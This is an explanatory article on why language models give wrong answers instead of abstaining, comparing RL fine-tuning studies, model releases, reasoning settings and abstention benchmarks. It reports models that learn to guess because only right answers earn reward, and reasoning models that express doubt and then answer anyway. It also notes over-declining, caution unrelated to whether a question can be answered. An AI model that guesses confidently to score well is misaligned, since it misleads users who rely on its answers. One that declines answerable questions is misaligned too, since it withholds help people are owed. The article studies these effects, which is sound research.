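OpenAI expected o4-mini's weak result because smaller models know less about the world. The difference between o1 and o3 could come from either a lower confidence threshold for answering or a gain in partial knowledge. About 41% of o3's additional attempts on PersonQA were correct, compared with 9% of GPT-5-mini's extra guesses on SimpleQA.

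OpenAI had trained both models with reinforcement learning, so comparing them can't show that it caused the change. As Willison noted, OpenAI seemed not to have published further details of PersonQA, so outsiders couldn't check which questions o1 had declined.

### The "hallucination tax"

A better test is to measure the same model's behavior before and after reinforcement learning. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, did this with four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, but in standard training that reply received a reward of 0, the same as a wrong answer.

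The researchers then tested the models on three sets of questions with no answer. One set contained 600 word problems, and another contained 1,032 questions such as where all aliens are located. For the third, they had OpenAI's o3-mini alter competition problems so that they no longer had a solution, and kept 246 that people had verified. In one of these problems, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive whole numbers. The task is to find the erased number from the average of the rest, but the altered version omits where the list starts. A model with standard training assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

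All four models declined to answer less often on all three sets after training. On the word problems, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%. After training, most rates were below 10%, and many were 1% or less.

These models rarely declined to answer even before the training, so the "tax" removed a small amount of caution. Shi and colleagues also counted a reply as a refusal only if the model put the exact words "I don't know" in its answer box. A reply that pointed out the missing information but then gave a number would rightly have counted as a failure, but so would a reply that pointed it out and left the box empty.

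The team tested whether the reward was responsible by replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarding the model for declining those. With this change, Qwen2.5-7B declined 73% of the altered competition problems instead of 1%. Its accuracy on ordinary mathematics fell by 0 to 8 points, depending on the test. The method, the model and most of the data were the same, so this is good evidence that the model had rarely declined because it got no reward for doing so.

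The same change had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the smallest model, which declined only 1% of the altered problems until the share of unanswerable training problems reached 30%. For the larger models, the results on factual questions may look better than they were. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99% of the unanswerable factual questions, but the researchers used only mathematics to test whether the models still answered answerable questions. A model that had learned to decline nearly everything outside mathematics would have got the same score.

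A newer test suggests that adding unanswerable questions to training doesn't reliably stop models from guessing. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trained search agents, which are models that look up information before answering. Reinforcement learning with unanswerable questions could produce a model that declined to answer 52.2% of the time when it started from scratch. But a model that had already learned from example searches kept answering unanswerable questions even after this training.

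The 2026 research survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* concludes that reinforcement learning systematically makes models less likely to decline to answer, but it describes the effect of complete post-training programs on hallucination as still under debate.

### Errors that abstention can't explain

Part of that debate arises because studies measure different things. Yao and colleagues found that four models trained with both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning on reasoning became more accurate on factual questions. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 28.5% on SimpleQA, compared with 23.8% for the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3. Three models trained with reinforcement learning alone mostly became less accurate, and one fell from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA. The study reports only accuracy, so we can't tell from it whether the additional right answers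 replaced wrong answers or abstentions.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) compared longer answers from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with those from their non-reasoning counterparts on six benchmarks. On average, the share of claims that were true was more than ten percentage points lower for both reasoning models. QwQ-32B gave more detailed answers than its counterpart, much as o3 made more claims than o1, but 38.3% of its claims were true, compared with 51.4% for its counterpart. DeepSeek-R1 gave less detail than its counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, and still made more errors, so a greater willingness to make claims can't be the whole explanation.

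Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, provide stronger evidence of a separate cause. They compared six reasoning models with six similar non-reasoning models on three benchmarks and found more hallucination in the reasoning models. On one benchmark, HaluEval, the models had to choose which of two answers was correct, so a drop in abstentions couldn't have raised the error rate. Li and Ng examined 200 HaluEval questions that DeepSeek-V3 got right and DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, and traced most of R1's errors to mistakes in its reasoning.

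In their explanation, a model rarely gets a reward on hard problems, which makes training unstable. If it succeeds once in 100 attempts, it learns nothing from 99 of them and gets a large correction from the other. To find right answers, it must keep trying varied responses, many of them false. It can also get stuck giving the same wrong answer, because it never earns a reward that would push it toward the right one.

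This theory describes how reinforcement learning can go wrong, but Li and Ng's comparison doesn't test it directly, because four of their six reasoning models were trained to copy DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and had no reinforcement learning of their own.

### Incentives or poor self-knowledge?

A model that can't tell its good guesses from its bad ones would also give many wrong answers, whatever its developers rewarded. Yao and colleagues found signs of this problem in models with only supervised fine-tuning or only reinforcement learning. The probability of an answer became a worse guide to whether it was right, and the models' internal activity carried less information about their uncertainty. In models with both kinds of training, the internal activity carried more. Training can therefore damage a model's ability to recognize a bad guess as well as its tendency to withhold one.

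Several results suggest that models often have a usable signal of whether an answer is right but don't act on it. The consistency check used only the model's own answers and its judgment of whether they agreed, and it removed about two thirds of GPT-5's errors. GPT-5-mini's abstentions were also well chosen. Neither result should have been possible if poor self-knowledge were the main problem. The negative scores at high penalties are harder to interpret, since a model could answer too often either from habit or because it overestimates its chance of being right.

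Leaderboards give developers a reason to train models to guess, but evidently don't force them to. Developers can train on other rewards. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the size of a reward for "I don't know" to control the balance between accuracy and errors. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank giving no answer above giving a wrong one, and the company released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA.

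Both explanations can hold for the same model. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, training only for right answers often weakened the models' confidence signals, as the self-knowledge account would predict. Yet the error rate among answered questions usually fell when the models were compared at the same share of questions answered. A developer could have reduced errors by keeping the models abstaining as often as before, but the reward itself gave them no incentive to do so.

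## What do the models of 2025 and 2026 show?

Some newer models guess more than older ones, but not all do. In 2025 and 2026, some releases made far fewer errors than their predecessors and others made more, sometimes within the same product line.

When AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. By March 2026, Jackson and colleagues had results for about 250 combinations of model and settings, 16 of which gave more right answers than wrong ones. These results are the best for comparing models, because later changes to the grading and the questions make newer figures hard to compare with older ones.

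The table below shows a selection of models, each at its highest listed reasoning setting. The error rate is calculated from the two columns before it.

| Developer and model | Released | Accuracy | Conditional error rate | Error rate | Abstained or partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | Dec 2024 | 35% | 69% | 45% | 20% |
| OpenAI o3 | Apr 2025 | 38% | 87% | 54% | 8% |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 41% | 82% | 49% | 11% |
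| OpenAI GPT-5.1 | Nov 2025 | 38% | 51% | 32% | 30% |
| OpenAI GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 44% | 80% | 45% | 11% |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | Jun 2025 | 39% | 87% | 53% | 8% |
| Google Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 56% | 91% | 40% | 4% |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 55% | 50% | 22% | 22% |
| Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 22% | 29% | 22% | 56% |
| Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 2025 | 32% | 47% | 32% | 36% |
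| Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 40% | 46% | 28% | 32% |
| Z AI GLM-4.7 | Dec 2025 | 29% | 90% | 64% | 7% |
| Z AI GLM-5 | Feb 2026 | 27% | 34% | 25% | 48% |

The last column slightly overstates how often a model abstained because it also counts partial answers. Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of questions, so it abstained on 6.6%. Partial answers made up the other 2.4 points of the 9% it got neither right nor wrong.

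### Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.5: fewer errors at a higher rate

Gemini 3 Pro gave 17 more right answers per 100 questions than Gemini 2.5 Pro and 13 fewer wrong ones, but it ranks behind the older model on conditional error rate, at 91% against 87%. If that rate had stayed at 87%, the gain in accuracy would have removed about 15 wrong answers per 100 questions. The newer model was also slightly more likely to answer, which added back less than two.

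OpenAI's GPT-5.5 changed in the same way. In April 2026, Jackson and colleagues listed its accuracy as 57% and its net score as 20, which implies an error rate of about 37% and a conditional error rate of about 86%. Compared with GPT-5, it gave about 16 more right answers and 12 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, but its conditional error rate was about four points higher.

Most users would be better off with the newer model in both cases. The high rates still matter because they show that these models nearly always answered even when they lacked the correct answer.

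### Sonnet 4.5 and o3: more right answers and more wrong ones

Per 100 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave ten more right answers and ten more wrong answers than Sonnet 4, and abstained 20 fewer times. About half of each model's answers were right, so both net scores (right answers minus wrong ones) were close to zero.

The added answers were right as often as the old ones, which suggests that Sonnet 4.5 had learned more. If the only change had been a lower threshold for answering, the added answers would probably have been right less often. Its successor, Sonnet 4.6, gave eight more right answers per 100 questions and four fewer wrong ones.

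The change from o1 to o3 looks more like added guessing. Accuracy rose by about 4 points and the error rate by about 8, so fewer than a third of the additional attempts were right. OpenAI had found the same pattern on PersonQA, and these results confirm it on a test that OpenAI did not design.

GPT-5.2 also gave about 6 more right answers and 13 more wrong ones per 100 questions than GPT-5.1. Part of the difference comes from GPT-5.2's higher reasoning setting. At its medium setting, GPT-5.2 was as accurate as GPT-5.1 at its high setting, about 38%, but it was still wrong on 38% of questions, compared with 32% for GPT-5.1.

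### Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5 and GPT-6 Astra: far fewer errors

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro three months after Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model answered 22% of questions wrong, down from 40%, while its accuracy fell by less than one point. If the older model had withheld 18 answers per 100 questions at random, it would have lost about 11 right ones. The newer model must therefore have been good at picking which answers to withhold, or have learned enough new facts to make up for the right answers it withheld.

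The change from GLM-4.7 to GLM-5 was even larger. The error rate fell by 39 points, while accuracy fell by only about 2 points.

GPT-6 Astra made fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was also more accurate. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that Astra's conditional error rate was 51%, compared with 92% for Sol, and that its accuracy was 4 points higher. Total errors therefore fell by at least 45%, whatever Sol's accuracy was, because the conditional error rate nearly halved and the share of questions not answered correctly also shrank.

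The conditional error rate of OpenAI's models has both risen and fallen across releases. It was 82% for GPT-5, 51% for GPT-5.1, 80% for GPT-5.2, about 86% for GPT-5.5, 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra. A steady effect of scale would not produce these swings, but changes in post-training could.

### The effect of reasoning effort

Many recent models let users choose how long the model reasons before answering. This setting can change the results as much as a new release does. The table shows accuracy followed by the error rate for three OpenAI models in the March results. "Least" means minimal reasoning for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, and none for GPT-5.2.

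| Model | Least | Medium | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28% right, 62% wrong | 39% right, 49% wrong | 41% right, 49% wrong |
| GPT-5.2 | 29% right, 43% wrong | 38% right, 38% wrong | 44% right, 45% wrong |
| GPT-5 mini | 18% right, 72% wrong | 22% right, 33% wrong | 24% right, 41% wrong |

Going from little or no reasoning to a medium amount led all three models to give more right answers and fewer wrong ones. With reasoning beyond that, accuracy kept rising, but GPT-5.2 gave 7 more wrong answers per 100 questions and GPT-5 mini gave 8 more. Longer reasoning may help a model recall a fact it would otherwise have missed, or it may lead it to guess when it would otherwise have declined to answer.

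More effort doesn't always produce more wrong answers. When Gemini 3 Pro went from its low setting to its high one, accuracy rose from 47% to 56% and the error rate fell from 45% to 40%. Extra effort did not raise GPT-6 Astra's net score, which Jackson and colleagues listed in September as 44 with high effort and 43 with the next setting up.

A fair comparison between two releases therefore needs matching settings. Even then, the comparison is only approximate, because developers define settings such as "high" differently and change their meaning between models.

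### Model size

The sizes of open-weight models are known because their developers publish the parameters. Among these models, accuracy on AA-Omniscience rises with size, so Artificial Analysis (2026) took the high accuracy of Claude Fable 5 in June as a sign that it could be larger than Anthropic's earlier public models.

The relationship is easiest to see within one family. These are the March results for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models with reasoning.

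| Parameters | Accuracy | Conditional error rate | Error rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 1% | 37% | 36% | −35 |
| 4 billion | 13% | 80% | 70% | −57 |
| 9 billion | 15% | 82% | 70% | −56 |
| 27 billion | 21% | 80% | 63% | −42 |
| 35 billion | 20% | 84% | 67% | −46 |
| 122 billion | 25% | 85% | 64% | −40 |
| 397 billion | 31% | 89% | 61% | −30 |

Accuracy rises at almost every step. The small dip at 35 billion parameters may be because that model uses only about 3 billion of them at a time, while the 27-billion model uses all of its parameters.

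The error rate nearly doubles between the smallest model and the next, then falls slowly. From 4 billion to 397 billion parameters, the family's right answers rose by about 19 per 100 questions. About 10 of those replaced abstentions or partial answers, and about 8 replaced errors. The conditional error rate therefore kept rising even as the models made fewer errors.

The net score follows size even less closely. The smallest model gets almost nothing right, yet it outscores every other model in the family except the largest, because it gives no usable answer to most questions.

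In Google's Gemma 3 family, the error rate similarly rose and then fell as the models got larger. It was 32% at 270 million parameters, 81% at 1 billion, 91% at 4 billion and 78% at 27 billion. In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, the 8-billion model was right on 8% of questions and wrong on 38%, while the 70-billion model was right on 19% and wrong on 60%.

This rise and fall is what we would expect from partial knowledge, but it doesn't prove that explanation. The smallest models may decline to answer for another reason, such as failing to follow the question, and developers don't always give every size in a family the same post-training.

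Across model families, a model's size doesn't reliably predict how often it guesses. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest conditional error rate on AA-Omniscience, at 1%. Models of that size know very few of the answers, so it must have declined nearly every question.

Reasoning can raise or lower a model's conditional error rate. When GLM-4.6 reasoned, its accuracy rose from 21% to 27%, but its error rate rose from 52% to 69% and its conditional error rate from 66% to 95%. Reasoning cut Claude 3.7 Sonnet's conditional error rate from 52% to 39%, while its accuracy stayed at 28%.

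### When a second model answers some of the questions

When safety filters flag a message to Anthropic's Fable 5, for example because it touches on biology or cybersecurity, Claude Opus 4.8 can answer it instead. Artificial Analysis found that this happened on 9% of AA-Omniscience questions.

Evaluators differ in how they count these replies. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis included them and published blended scores. Vals AI, another testing company, published one set of scores that included them and another that counted every refusal as a failure.

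The blending makes Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 harder to compare, because the newer model could pass flagged requests to either Opus 4.8 or the more recent Opus 5. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points between the two Fable models, and a change of fallback could account for the whole rise. For example, overall accuracy would rise by 1.8 points if the new fallback were 20 points more accurate on 9% of the questions. The scores describe the product fairly, since users get the blended answers, but they are a less reliable measure of what changed inside the Fable model.

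### A new grader in August 2026

On August 6, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced Gemini 3 Flash Preview with GPT-5.6 Luna as the language model that grades AA-Omniscience replies. GPT-5.6 Luna had agreed closely with human judgment in the company's tests. The company said the effect on scores was small, and most models moved by less than a point on its Intelligence Index, an average of several benchmarks.

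The effect on AA-Omniscience seems to have been larger. In June, Fable 5 had a net score of 40, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* gave its conditional error rate as 55%. Those two figures imply an accuracy of about 61%. The results published after the change differ noticeably from these.

| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | After the August change |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | about 61% | 65.4% |
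| Conditional error rate | 55% | 63.6% |
| Error rate | about 21% | about 22% |
| Abstained or partial | about 17% | about 13% |
| Net score | 40 | 43 |

The new grader probably marked some replies correct that the old one had counted as partial answers or abstentions. Total errors hardly changed, but the conditional error rate rose by nearly nine points, about as much as it rose from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Comparing the June figure for Fable 5 with the September figure for Fable 5.1 would therefore have shown a rise of almost 18 points, twice the real increase.

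Opus 5 shows a similar jump. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* put the model's conditional error rate at launch at 50%, 14 points higher than its predecessor's. After the change, Artificial Analysis listed Opus 5 with 61% accuracy and a net score of 37, which implies a conditional error rate of about 62%.

These shifts can have little effect on the Intelligence Index. At the time, AA-Omniscience accuracy made up 8% of the Index, and one minus the conditional error rate made up 4%. For Fable 5, the gain in accuracy added about 0.3 points, and the higher conditional error rate subtracted about the same amount.

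Earlier, in the first half of 2026, Artificial Analysis had also replaced the original grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, because Google was retiring it. This may be why GPT-5 and Grok 4, which both scored 39% in the original paper, scored about 41% in the March results. The March page also mistakenly gives Claude Opus 4.1 a conditional error rate of 0%, and lists no accuracy for it. The paper had given that model a net score of 4.8. With no errors, it could only have got that score by answering fewer than 5% of the questions correctly, so the zero is almost certainly a missing value.

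The August grader change also affects the comparison between OpenAI's models. GPT-5.5's figure of about 86% comes from the old grader and GPT-5.6 Sol's 92% from the new one, so the two models may not differ at all in how readily they guess. The change doesn't explain the fall from Sol to GPT-6 Astra, because Artificial Analysis reported both of those figures after it.

### The new questions of October 2026

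In October, Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1 of its question set, which removes the easiest questions and the 600 that the company had made public, adds new questions, and corrects ambiguous ones. Most models score lower on this version, but Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher, with a net score of 46 instead of 43. A chart that joined the two versions would wrongly show most models getting worse and this one improving.

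Some of the new questions are public, so developers may train on them. When it launched version 1.1, Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' net scores on the public and private questions and found an average difference of 0.2 points. The two sets were therefore about equally hard at the start. If a model later did much better on the public set, training on those questions would be the likely reason.

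The leading models on the new version differ widely in how often they abstain. Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Carbon first, with a net score of 54 and a conditional error rate of 11%. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest conditional error rate, 4%. Argon is not among the three models with the highest net scores, so its net score can't be above Fable 5.1's 46, and its accuracy can't be above about 49%. The table uses an assumed accuracy of 48% for Argon. The other figures marked "about" can be calculated from the published ones.

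| Model | Accuracy | Error rate | Abstained or partial | Accuracy among attempted questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | about 93% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | about 76% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% (assumed) | about 2% | about 50% | about 96% | about 46 |

On these figures, Fable 5.1 and Argon have almost the same net score, but Fable 5.1 gives 20 more right answers and 20 more wrong ones per 100 questions. Fable 5.1 is the better choice if a wrong answer does less harm than a right one does good. For example, a programmer looking for the name of a library function can test a suggestion immediately, so a model that nearly always answers is useful. Argon suits someone who will act on the answer without checking it, such as a clerk copying a filing deadline into a calendar. It gives no answer half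 the time, but about 24 of every 25 answers it does give are right.

Carbon is a better choice than Fable 5.1 for most purposes that depend on recall alone. It gives about 9 fewer right answers per 100 questions but about 17 fewer wrong ones, so Fable 5.1 is better only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Carbon is also better than Argon unless a wrong answer does more than about four times as much harm as a right answer does good.

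These comparisons describe the models as their developers released them. If Fable 5.1 could rank its own answers well, a developer might lower its error rate to Argon's by withholding the half of its answers it was less certain about. The published totals don't show whether that would work, because they give only one point on each model's risk-coverage curve.

Small gaps between the leaders mean little. Each model answers the 3,000 questions only once. Treating the questions as a random sample gives a margin of error of about 1.7 points for Fable 5.1's accuracy and about 3 points for its net score. Claude Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48, and its two-point lead is within that margin, but Carbon's eight-point lead is larger. These results predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the ranking may already have changed.

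The Intelligence Index penalizes guessing more than the net score does. According to Artificial Analysis, it now gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the conditional error rate a weight of 5%. With these weights, a model as accurate as Fable 5.1 can score very slightly lower after learning a new fact. Suppose it gave a right answer to one more question per 100, where it had abstained before. The gain in accuracy would add 0.10 points to the Index. But its 22 wrong answers would now be out of 31 questions not answered correctly, instead of 32, so the conditional error rate would rise by 2.2 points and subtract 0.11. Less accurate models don't have this problem. GPT-5, with its March results, would gain from any added answer that had more than about a 72% chance of being right.

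### Do other tests agree?

The experiment on consistency checks by Kalai and colleagues included ordinary SimpleQA results for four of the models in the March AA-Omniscience results. The AA-Omniscience figures for Claude Opus 4.5 are for the version with reasoning.

| Model | AA-Omniscience | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% right, 40% wrong | 71% right, 28% wrong |
| GPT-5 | 41% right, 49% wrong | 49% right, 44% wrong |
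| Grok 4 | 41% right, 38% wrong | 49% right, 47% wrong |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46% right, 32% wrong | 37% right, 30% wrong |

On both tests, Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate of the four models and also the most likely to give a wrong answer when it didn't have the right one. Claude Opus 4.5 was the least likely to do so on both.

Grok 4 abstained on only about 4% of the SimpleQA questions but abstained or answered partially on 21% of the AA-Omniscience questions. The instructions may explain the difference, since only those for AA-Omniscience encouraged models to admit ignorance. GPT-5's rate changed much less, from about 7% to 11%. Grok 4 therefore made fewer errors than GPT-5 on one test and more on the other, so a company choosing between them would need to test both models with the instructions it plans to use.

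## Do newer models recognise questions that have no answer?

A model can improve on SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience by learning more facts, but that doesn't help with questions that have no answer. On a set of such questions, accuracy is always zero and every attempt is an error:

error rate = 1 − abstention rate

A model can make fewer errors on unanswerable questions only by recognising that they can't be answered. To do that, it has to examine the question or the evidence, whereas declining when it can't recall a fact requires it to judge its own memory. Doing well on one kind of test therefore doesn't guarantee doing well on the other.

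### Three questions without an answer

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, give an example of a question with a false premise. Someone asks a household robot what the teddy bear on the bed is made of, but there is no teddy bear on the bed. Any material the robot names is invented. The right reply is that there is no teddy bear there.

An underspecified question leaves out something the model needs to answer it. In an example from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a dog's prescription is for 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram of body weight, and the owner asks how much to give her. The dose would be 50 milligrams for a 10-kilogram dog and 150 for a 30-kilogram one, so the model should ask what the dog weighs.

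Sometimes a question is sound but the model lacks the evidence to answer it. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DECLINECRAFT*, asked models how many armor points copper horse armor gives in the video game Minecraft. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 32B had wiki pages from before the item's page appeared, which covered only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor. Gemma replied that the pages did not contain the answer, while Qwen replied that the item was not in the game and so gave 0 points. Llama 3.3 70B, which had no pages to consult in this trial, replied 8. The correct figure is 4, which these models had no way to know but a later model could learn.

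Such questions are common in ordinary speech. Wu and colleagues showed 50 people videos of indoor scenes and collected 500 questions they would ask a robot there. For 32.4% of the questions, the right response was to abstain.

### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko and colleagues collected 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones. They took 17 from earlier research and made three by deleting the background from math and science problems, leaving only the final question. The datasets cover false premises, missing details, outdated information, matters of opinion and things nobody knows.

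The main measure is abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. A language model judged the replies, and its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

The 20 models, which included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored almost perfectly on one set of questions about unknown things and close to zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Average recall was almost the same across the Llama 3.1 models, which ranged from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters.

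That flat average may combine opposite trends. Models with higher accuracy tended to abstain more on math problems with missing information, but less on questions whose answers had changed since training.

Training models to reason had a clearer effect. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. Abstention fell even in math and science, which reasoning training concentrates on. Giving one of the models, s1.1, more room to reason made it more accurate, but its abstention stayed flat on one set of math problems and got worse on another. A likely cause is training that rewards models only for right answers.

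The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a problem and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. Recognizing a flawed question and declining to answer it are therefore partly separate. In AbstentionBench, a prompt describing when to abstain raised abstention recall without much unnecessary abstention, so some of the failures came from the models' default behavior.

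### Scores of newer models

In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial models from late 2025 on six of the AbstentionBench datasets. The table shows abstention recall.

| Problem with the question | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | 100% | 96% | 83% |
| Unclear what the user means | 100% | 84% | 96% |
| Matter of opinion | 86% | 93% | 100% |
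| Missing detail in a math problem | 62% | 68% | 62% |
| False premise | 56% | 59% | 67% |
| Outdated information | 73% | 36% | 20% |

On false premises and incomplete math problems, all three models failed to abstain about a third of the time or more. The exact percentages imply a sample of only 54 false-premise questions, which gives each score a margin of error of about 13 points. The order of the models in that row is therefore weak evidence of which one handles false premises better.

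The low scores on outdated information may not all reflect real failures. Kirichenko and colleagues counted a question as unanswerable if its answer had changed since the latest training cutoff among the models they tested. A newer model may have learned the new answer, and it is marked wrong for giving it unless someone has updated the labels.

Arena, a platform for comparing AI models, describes a stricter test called BullshitBench. Its 100 questions use real terms from fields such as finance and medicine but make no sense. A model gets full credit only if it identifies the question as incoherent and declines to engage with it.

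Newer models generally did better, but progress varied widely between developers. OpenAI's models rose from 12% with GPT-4o to 48% with GPT-5.4, while Anthropic's rose from 43% with Claude Opus 4.1 to 91% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three models that graded the replies, which could have raised its score. Larger models tended to score higher, but there were large exceptions. Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion parameters, scored 78%, while DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion, scored 13%.

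On the 100 nonsense questions, Google's score fell from 48% with Gemini 3 Pro to 37% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. With so few questions, the fall could be chance. But the same change of model nearly halved the error rate on AA-Omniscience, and that improvement on facts the models didn't know didn't carry over to nonsense questions.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) distinguishes recognising an unanswerable question from being cautious in general. It gave eight recent models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, once with the correct option and once with another wrong option in its place. A model that recognised unanswerable questions should have abstained much more often when the correct option was missing. On average, the abstention rate rose by only 5 percentage points. The increase was statistically significant for just two models, GPT-6 Astra (11.1 points) and Claude Fable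 5.1 (10.8 points).

The models differed far more in how often they abstained when the correct option was there, from 0% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 63% for Astra. Astra's caution on this test therefore had little to do with whether a question could be answered. The increase was probably small partly because a model that doesn't know the right answer can't notice that it is missing.

Progress has also been uneven among agents, which carry out tasks using software tools. *AgentAbstain* (2026) measured how often agents abstained from acting when they should have. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 40.9% for GPT-4o to 66.5% for GPT-5, but fell to 59.8% for the later GPT-5.5.

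An explicit option to abstain can help models recognise questions that have no answer. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) removed the data needed for 18 tasks and included the option of answering that the data were insufficient. Claude Opus 5.5 chose that option 59% of the time, and never chose it when the original data were available.

### DeclineCraft: when the documents don't contain the answer

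The question about copper horse armor comes from DeclineCraft, a test that Thakur and colleagues built from the Minecraft wiki. It has 700 questions that the wiki could answer as of March 31, 2025, and 300 about features whose pages appeared later. In the main condition, a search system gives the model five passages from the older pages before it replies, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The correct abstention rate is the share of the 300 unanswerable questions to which the model replies that it doesn't have the answer.

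Supplying passages raised the average correct abstention rate from 17.1% to 56.4% across 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Letting the models request more passages then lowered it to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions barely changed.

One example involves the Sulfur Cube, a creature the game added after the cutoff. Given five passages, GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined to list the creature's types. After more searches, it found a page about the Magma Cube, treated the two as the same creature and listed three sizes.

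Reasoning lowered the correct abstention rate by 14 points on average when the models had no passages, much as in AbstentionBench. With passages, it made almost no difference on average.

Thakur and colleagues also tested whether larger or newer models did better when given passages. They used Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings and run from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical). The last column below gives an approximate 95% confidence interval calculated from the number of models.

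| Relationship | Models | Correlation | *p* | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters and correct abstention | 20 | −0.24 | 0.31 | −0.6 to +0.2 |
| Release month and correct abstention | 27 | −0.16 | 0.42 | −0.5 to +0.2 |
| Total parameters and answer accuracy | 20 | +0.60 | 0.005 | +0.2 to +0.8 |

Larger models gave more accurate answers, but neither size nor release date had a significant association with correct abstention. With 20 models, only a correlation stronger than about 0.44 in either direction would be significant, so the results can't rule out a weak improvement or a moderate decline. They do make it unlikely that correct abstention rises with size as strongly as accuracy does.

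The range of models tested is also limited. Half of the 20 open models belong to the Qwen series, and models from one developer tend to share training methods. The seven closed models are all smaller, cheaper versions such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, so the results provide little evidence about the largest commercial models.

### Scale within a family: questions about a room

Comparing models from one family removes many differences in training, so it can reveal an effect of size that a mixed sample hides. Wu and colleagues compared models this way on embodied question answering, where a model answers questions about a place it has seen through a camera. They paired 1,636 unanswerable questions with 1,636 answerable ones.

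The researchers concluded that larger models were better at abstaining than smaller ones in the same family, but that this did not hold across families. Their detailed results for Qwen3-VL without reasoning show a limited improvement.

| Parameters | Abstention recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 24% | 67% |
| 4 billion | 28% | 81% |
| 8 billion | 34% | 82% |
| 32 billion | 31% | 88% |

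The larger models were better at choosing when to abstain, but recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained, peaked at 8 billion parameters. Even the best model answered about two thirds of these questions. With reasoning, recall was between 25% and 27% for the three smaller models and 22% for the largest.

DeclineCraft's results are mixed within model families too. In Gemma 3, correct abstention with passages rose from 57% at 4 billion parameters to 71% at 27 billion, but in Qwen3 without reasoning, it was 51% at 4 billion and 52% at 235 billion. Together with the flat Llama results from AbstentionBench, this suggests that any benefit of size is small and depends on how the developer trained the family.

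Differences between families were much larger. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest recall of any model in the main embodied comparison, at 43%, while people reached 91%. GPT-5 scored 22%, below a Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1%, although it had rejected more than 70% of the nonsense questions in BullshitBench. A model may therefore challenge a badly formed question about finance but still describe an object that isn't there, such as a teddy bear.

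Prompting was less useful here than in AbstentionBench. One prompt about when to abstain raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's abstention recall from 29% to 76% but lowered its precision from 77% to 57%. Half the questions were unanswerable, so abstaining at random would have given a precision of about 50%. The prompt mostly made the model abstain more often, largely regardless of whether it had the evidence to answer.

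### What should count as success?

A model can respond to an unanswerable question by correcting a false premise, asking for a missing detail or saying "I don't know", and graders treat these replies differently. AbstentionBench accepts any reply that avoids a direct answer, including one that adds caveats or answers only part of the question. BullshitBench gives only partial credit to a reply that points out a problem but still engages with the question.

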